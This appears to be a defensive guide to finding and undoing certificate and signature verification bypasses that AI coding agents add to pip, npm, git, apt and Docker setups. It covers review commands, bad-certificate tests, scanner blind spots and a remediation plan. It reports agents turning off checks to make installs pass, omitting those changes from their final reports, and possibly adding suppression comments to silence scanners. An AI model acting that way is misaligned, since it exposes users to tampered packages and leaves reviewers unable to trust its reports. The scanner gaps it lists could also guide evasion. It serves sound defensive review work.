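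For an install bypass, what the agent leaves out of its final message is probably a bigger problem. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with their logs in the same 5,851 sessions that Yang and colleagues used. The messages mentioned about one action in eleven. Many of the others were presumably file reads and searches, which a summary can reasonably skip, and the figure doesn't show how often agents omit a changed setting. But the messages covered no more of the work in sessions that people later had to correct.

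Pull request descriptions seem more dependable. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) finds that agents' descriptions generally match their changes in meaning. The study measures overall similarity, though, so a description could score well and still leave out a change to `strict-ssl`.

A second model can check the agent's report against the log. Yang and colleagues built such a checker on GPT-6 Astra. It scored 93% on a measure that gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight, about 13 points more than the same model scored with a one-line request. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's model accepted 37 of 63 claims that a person reading the same log judged unsupported, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts. Even a good checker judges only what the report claims, so it can accept a report that truthfully says "all tests pass" but omits the bypass. Asking the second model which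 commands in the log changed a verification setting is more useful.

### Reviewing a finished task

Start with the repository. These commands search the agent's change for the settings described in earlier sections:

```
P='trusted[-_]host|insecure|strict[-_]ssl|reject_?unauthorized|ssl_?(no_?)?verify'
P="$P|trusted[=:] *yes|allow-?un(authenticated|trusted)|verify-(peer|host)"
P="$P|check-(valid|date)|no-check-cert|gpgcheck|package-lock=false"
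git diff --merge-base main | grep -nEi "^[-+].*($P)"
git status --short --ignored
```

The `git diff` line compares the current files with the point where the work branched off from `main`. It searches deleted lines too, because removing `strict-ssl=true` from a project can bring a user's `strict-ssl=false` back into effect. `git status` lists the new and ignored files that the diff leaves out, often including a `.env` file. The search will find some harmless lines and miss `curl -k`, which is too short to search for reliably, so any new `curl` command needs reading.

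`git grep -nEi "$P"` runs the same search on all tracked files and finds exceptions that were there before the agent started.

The next step is to look outside the repository. The commands below have to run as the same user as the agent's commands, and in the same container or on the same machine, because otherwise they would read different files.

| Place | Command | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
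| pip | `python -m pip config debug` | Every settings file pip looks for, with its values |
| npm | `npm config list` | Current settings, grouped by where they come from |
| git | `git config list --show-origin --show-scope` | Every value with its file and level |
| apt settings | `apt-config dump` | The combined settings, without file names |
| apt sources | `grep -rni -e trusted -e insecure -e check- /etc/apt/sources.list*` | Exceptions for individual repositories |
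| Shell | `env` | Variables in the current session |
| Image variables | `docker image inspect my-service` | Variables, inherited ones included, and `ONBUILD` instructions |
| Image instructions | `docker image history --no-trunc my-service` | The instructions that built the image and its base |
| Docker daemon | `docker info` | Registries exempt from certificate verification |

Several of these depend on the current folder. Simplified Guide's *How to list effective Git configuration* points out that git can't read a repository's own settings from outside that repository, and that older versions of git need `git config --list` instead. npm has to run inside the project to read its `.npmrc`, and pip needs the project's Python environment to be active. No pip command lists the options in a requirements file, so the text search has to cover those.

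With exceptions for single addresses, a list of git settings can be hard to interpret. This command prints the value that applies to one address, or nothing if no file sets one:

`git config --get-urlmatch http.sslVerify https://github.com/example/tools.git`

It ignores `GIT_SSL_NO_VERIFY`, which only `env` reveals.

`apt-config dump` also prints default values, so an `AllowInsecureRepositories` line matters only if its value is true. If it is, `grep -rn AllowInsecure /etc/apt/apt.conf*` finds the file that sets it.

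An image's history also helps to show whether a line came from the base image. In an example from PythonSpeed's *A tableau of crimes and misfortunes*, the top layers are two minutes old and the ones below them seven weeks old, which suggests that the older ones came with the base. A `COPY` line in that listing has only a hash where the file's name would be, so a copied `.npmrc` is easy to miss. To see what npm would actually use, run it in the image:

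`docker run --rm --entrypoint npm my-service config list`

For a CI pipeline, someone has to run the same commands in a job on the runner and open the settings pages where GitHub or GitLab stores variables.

The last step is to compare the findings with the agent's report and command log. If the log contains `npm config set strict-ssl false` but the setting is gone, the agent may have removed it, and only the packages it downloaded while the setting was active still need checking. If a setting is present but not in the log, another agent or a colleague may have left it long before, and `ls -l` shows when the file was last modified.

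### Testing with a bad certificate

A list of settings can miss a bypass that a wrapper script or shell alias adds to each command. A behavioural test doesn't have this weakness. It points the tool at a server with a deliberately bad certificate and looks at whether the tool refuses. The website badssl.com offers hosts for this:

```
npm ping --registry=https://expired.badssl.com/
git ls-remote https://expired.badssl.com/test.git
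node -e "fetch('https://expired.badssl.com').then(
  r => console.log('accepted', r.status), e => console.log(e.cause))"
```

All three should report an expired certificate. npm and git will fail even with verification off, because badssl.com is neither a package registry nor a git server, but the error will then be about a missing page or repository.

Automated tests of TLS software make the same distinction. Debian's *badssl.rs*, a copy of one library's tests, requires the connection to the expired host to fail with "certificate expired" and the one to a self-signed host with "UnknownIssuer". A similar list from Tcl, a programming language, expects "Hostname mismatch" from `wrong.host.badssl.com`. Trying all three kinds of certificate is useful because some settings, such as apt's `Verify-Host`, turn off only part of the check. A run against the tool's normal server should then succeed,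 which rules out a broken network.

The public site can't reveal an exception that covers only certain hosts. If pip trusts just `pypi.org`, it will still refuse badssl.com. The bad certificate has to come from a server that answers to the name `pypi.org`, and one can set that up in a throwaway container, started as root from the image under test:

```
unset HTTPS_PROXY https_proxy
openssl req -x509 -newkey rsa:2048 -nodes -days 1 -subj /CN=pypi.org \
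  -addext subjectAltName=DNS:pypi.org -keyout key.pem -out cert.pem
openssl s_server -accept 443 -cert cert.pem -key key.pem -www -quiet </dev/null &
echo "127.0.0.1 pypi.org" >> /etc/hosts
python -m pip download --no-deps --no-cache-dir requests
```

The second and third commands create a self-signed certificate and a small web server that uses it, and the `/etc/hosts` line directs pip to that server. If pip verifies certificates, its output includes an error about a self-signed certificate. If it has the exception, it reads the server's page and finds no packages. In both cases pip ends by reporting that it found no matching distribution, so the lines above that message show whether it verified the certificate.

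A local server also avoids a problem with inspecting proxies. Behind such a proxy, the tool can verify only its connection to the proxy and must rely on the proxy to check the real server, as US-CERT's *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security* explained in 2017. Many proxies did this badly at the time. If the proxy accepts badssl.com's expired certificate and substitutes its own, a correctly configured npm will accept the connection too. US-CERT recommends using the site to test the proxy. A client should refuse the same connections through the proxy that it refuses directly. This test can mislead if the proxy exempts badssl.com from inspection, as one product did by default when CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, tested it. The testers had to change its settings first.

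A reviewer can test apt's signature check by adding a local folder with an unsigned package list as a source. `apt-get update` should reject it. If it only warns, the machine has a setting that allows unsigned repositories in general. This test won't reveal `trusted=yes` on another source.

### What scanners match and what they miss

Teams can run a scanner on every change to look for bypasses. Checkov, which checks configuration files, has the most relevant rules for Dockerfiles. Semgrep searches code and other text for patterns, and lintai covers agent instruction files.

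| Scanner and rule | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Checkov `CKV2_DOCKER_4`, `CKV2_DOCKER_16` | pip's `--trusted-host` flag; the variable `PIP_TRUSTED_HOST` |
| Checkov `CKV2_DOCKER_12`, `CKV2_DOCKER_13` | npm's `strict-ssl` as a variable; as an option set to false |
| Checkov `CKV2_DOCKER_6`, `CKV2_DOCKER_14` | `NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED`; `GIT_SSL_NO_VERIFY` with any value |
| Checkov `CKV2_DOCKER_7`, `CKV2_DOCKER_8`, `CKV2_DOCKER_9` | Flags that skip signature checks in apk, apt-get, and dnf or yum |
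| Semgrep `curl-insecure` | `curl` with `-k` or `--insecure`, in any text file |
| Semgrep `bypass-tls-verification` | JavaScript or TypeScript code that turns verification off in Node |
| lintai `SEC461` | `pip config set global.trusted-host` in agents' instruction files |

Checkov lists no Dockerfile rule for git's `http.sslVerify`, apt's `trusted=yes` or a settings file added with `COPY`. A Dockerfile containing `RUN git config --global http.sslVerify false` could therefore pass every listed rule.

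hadolint is a popular checker for Dockerfiles, but a clean result from it is no evidence about install verification. The rules that Hackage's *hadolint* page lists for version 2.15.1 concern matters such as fixed package versions and labels. None covers a certificate or signature check, although the page calls its list incomplete. The `--trusted-registry` option sounds relevant but only warns about base images from registries that the user hasn't approved.

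Trail of Bits' *30 new Semgrep rules* (2024) includes `curl-insecure`. Most of its rules for shell commands use Semgrep's generic mode, which Trail of Bits describes as "glorified text search". This mode finds a bad command in a script, a Dockerfile, a pipeline or a page of documentation, but it also flags commented-out commands. *curl-insecure* looks for `-k` on its own, so it would probably miss `curl -fsSLk`. Semgrep's *bypass-tls-verification* applies only to JavaScript and TypeScript, so it won't find the environment variable it looks for if that variable is set in a Dockerfile or an `.env` file.

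A scanner rule can miss a bypass that is written slightly differently from the pattern it matches. The lintai rule for `GIT_SSL_NO_VERIFY` matches the values `1` and `true`, but git also skips verification when the value is `false`. `SEC461` matches `global.trusted-host`, but `pip config set install.trusted-host` has the same effect on installs. A team that relies on a scanner should test it on a file containing the bypasses the team expects it to catch.

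Severity ratings don't reflect how long a bypass lasts. Palo Alto Networks, the company behind Checkov, publishes its own versions of these rules. It gives a high severity to the flag, in *Dockerfile certificate validation is disabled with the pip '--trusted-host' option misconfiguration*. It gives a medium severity to *Dockerfile uses a trusted host with pip misconfiguration detected in code*, whose number corresponds to Checkov's rule for the variable. But a variable set in an `ENV` line lasts far longer than the flag, so anyone who sorts findings by severity would deal with these two in the wrong order.

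All of these scanners read files in the repository. They can't see a developer's `.npmrc`, a GitLab group variable or what a base image contributes, and they may not recognise a setting that a script puts together from variables. Two lines at the start of a pipeline job catch some of these, because they read the values in effect there:

```
test "$(npm config get strict-ssl)" = true
test -z "${GIT_SSL_NO_VERIFY+set}"
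```

The job stops if either line fails. A flag on a later command would still get past them.

An agent trying to get a pipeline to pass might also silence the scanner. In hadolint, a comment above an instruction switches off a rule for that instruction, unless the team runs hadolint with `--disable-ignore-pragma`. Reviewers should treat a new suppression comment much like a new bypass.

### Removing a bypass from one company's systems

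Suppose the company from the pipeline example finds the lines its agent added and searches for more. The workflow file sets `npm_config_strict_ssl` on both `main` and `release/2.x`. An agent on another project left `strict-ssl=false` in the `.npmrc` of the runner's user. The `ci-node` image, which two services use as their base, also sets the variable with `ENV`.

It would be a mistake to start deleting straight away. The company first needs to know how long verification was off and what it downloaded in that time. This command shows when the variable entered or left any branch:

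`git log --all --format='%h %ad %s' -S npm_config_strict_ssl`

Somebody should also save the job logs, the lock files and the runner's `.npm` folder. That folder normally contains a record of what `npx` fetched, including the bundler that no lock file covers, and clearing the cache may destroy that record.

The next step is the repair, which in this case means putting the CA file on the runner and setting `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` in the workflow. Running `npm ci --strict-ssl=true` tests the repair while the old settings are still in place, because the flag overrides them all. If the install succeeds, deleting those settings won't break the next build.

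The deletion has to cover every level. On the runner, as the user that runs the jobs:

```
npm config delete strict-ssl --location=user
npm config delete strict-ssl --location=global
npm config list
```

npm's documentation describes `delete` as removing a key from all configuration files, but npm appears to change only one location at a time, the user's by default. The final `list` settles the matter.

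For pip, the same job takes one command per level:

```
python -m pip config --user unset global.trusted-host
python -m pip config --site unset global.trusted-host
python -m pip config --global unset global.trusted-host
```

Without a level option (`--user`, `--global` or `--site`), `pip config unset` changes only one file, so a copy of the setting may remain in another. Any `install.trusted-host` entry needs its own command. In git, `git config --global --unset-all http.sslVerify` removes the general setting, but each exception for a specific address (`http.<url>.sslVerify`) must be removed separately.

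To find the other branches, the company can run the earlier text search on all of them after a `git fetch`:

`git for-each-ref --format='%(refname)' refs/remotes | xargs -I{} git grep -nEi "$P" {}`

A search for the original commit's ID would miss branches to which somebody had copied the change by hand.

Then the packages. On a machine that never had the bypass, with an empty npm cache, `npm ci` in a fresh clone compares every hash in the lock file with what the real registry serves. The addresses in the lock file deserve a look as well, since an impostor could have put its own server there:

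`grep -o '"resolved": "[^"]*//[^/"]*' package-lock.json | sort | uniq -c`

The output should contain only hosts the team recognises. The saved `.npm` folder gives the bundler's version and hash. If the version was 5.1.0, the hash should match the output of `npm view example-bundler@5.1.0 dist.integrity`. The company can also rebuild release 2.4.0 with that bundler version and run `npm diff --diff=example-library@2.4.0` to compare the result with what it published. Some differences, such as a build date, may be harmless.

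If a hash doesn't match, a private mirror that repacks archives could be the reason. Until somebody has shown that, the company should assume that altered code ran on the runner with access to its secrets. Besides deleting the settings, it then has to wipe the machine, replace every credential the jobs could read, and warn the library's users.

The npm publishing token also went over the unverified connection, so it may have leaked even if the hashes match. The company should revoke it early but wait until the last bypass is gone to create a new one, which could otherwise leak in the same way.

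| Step | In this case | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
| Save the evidence | Job logs, lock files, the runner's `.npm` folder | The dates of the exposure are known |
| Revoke exposed credentials | The npm publishing token | npm rejects the old token |
| Fix the cause | CA file on the runner, `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` in the workflow | `npm ci --strict-ssl=true` works |
| Delete the setting | Workflow on `main`, runner's `.npmrc`, `ENV` line in `ci-node` | `npm config list` no longer shows it in any of these places |
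| Correct other branches | Workflow on `release/2.x`, with the CA setting added | The search of all branches finds nothing |
| Clear caches | `npm cache clean --force`, npm's `_npx` folder, the CI service's saved caches | The next job downloads everything again |
| Compare packages | Lock file, bundler, release 2.4.0 | All hashes match, or the company treats it as an attack |
| Rebuild images | `ci-node` with the CA, then both services | New containers have replaced the old ones |
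| Test | Bad certificate on the runner and in both services' images | npm refuses it and accepts the real registry |
| Issue new credentials | A new publishing token, limited to this package | The next release works |

Most of these steps will usually find nothing wrong, and not every case needs all of them. If an agent saved `strict-ssl=false` on one laptop this morning, and the developer has no npm token and has built nothing for others since, it is enough to fix the cause, delete the line, clear the cache and reinstall. More of the steps are worth doing when many people have used what was built while verification was off.

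### Keeping agents from adding another

The cheapest precaution is a written rule in the file of instructions that agents read. It should include the repair, because an agent that has only a prohibition still has a failed install:

```
If a certificate, hash or signature check fails, leave the check on.
The company CA is in /etc/company/ca.pem. For npm, set NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS to it.
If the check still fails, stop. Report the command, the host and the full error.
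In your final message, list every settings file you changed, also outside
this repository, or write "none".
```

The last instruction deals with the omissions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured. If an agent writes "none", a person or a second model can check that claim against the log. It is uncertain how well agents follow such a rule in a long session, so the rule doesn't replace the review.

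Running each task in a new container leaves less to review, so the reviewer can concentrate on the diff and any image or remote setting the agent changed. This works only if the container has its own home directory. Developers sometimes mount their real `.npmrc` or `.gitconfig` so the agent can log in, and if the mount is writable, the agent can change the original file.

Some agent permission systems, such as the one Anthropic documents for Claude Code, require separate approval for writes to package-manager and git settings. They leave ordinary project edits for the user to review in version control.

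The company's CA certificate should be installed before an agent starts, through the standard container image, the runners' setup and a group variable where the CI service supports one. Someone has to be responsible for that setup and replace the installed copies when the proxy's root certificate changes. The team that runs the proxy can distribute the new certificate a few weeks earlier, in a bundle with the old one, so that both work during the change.
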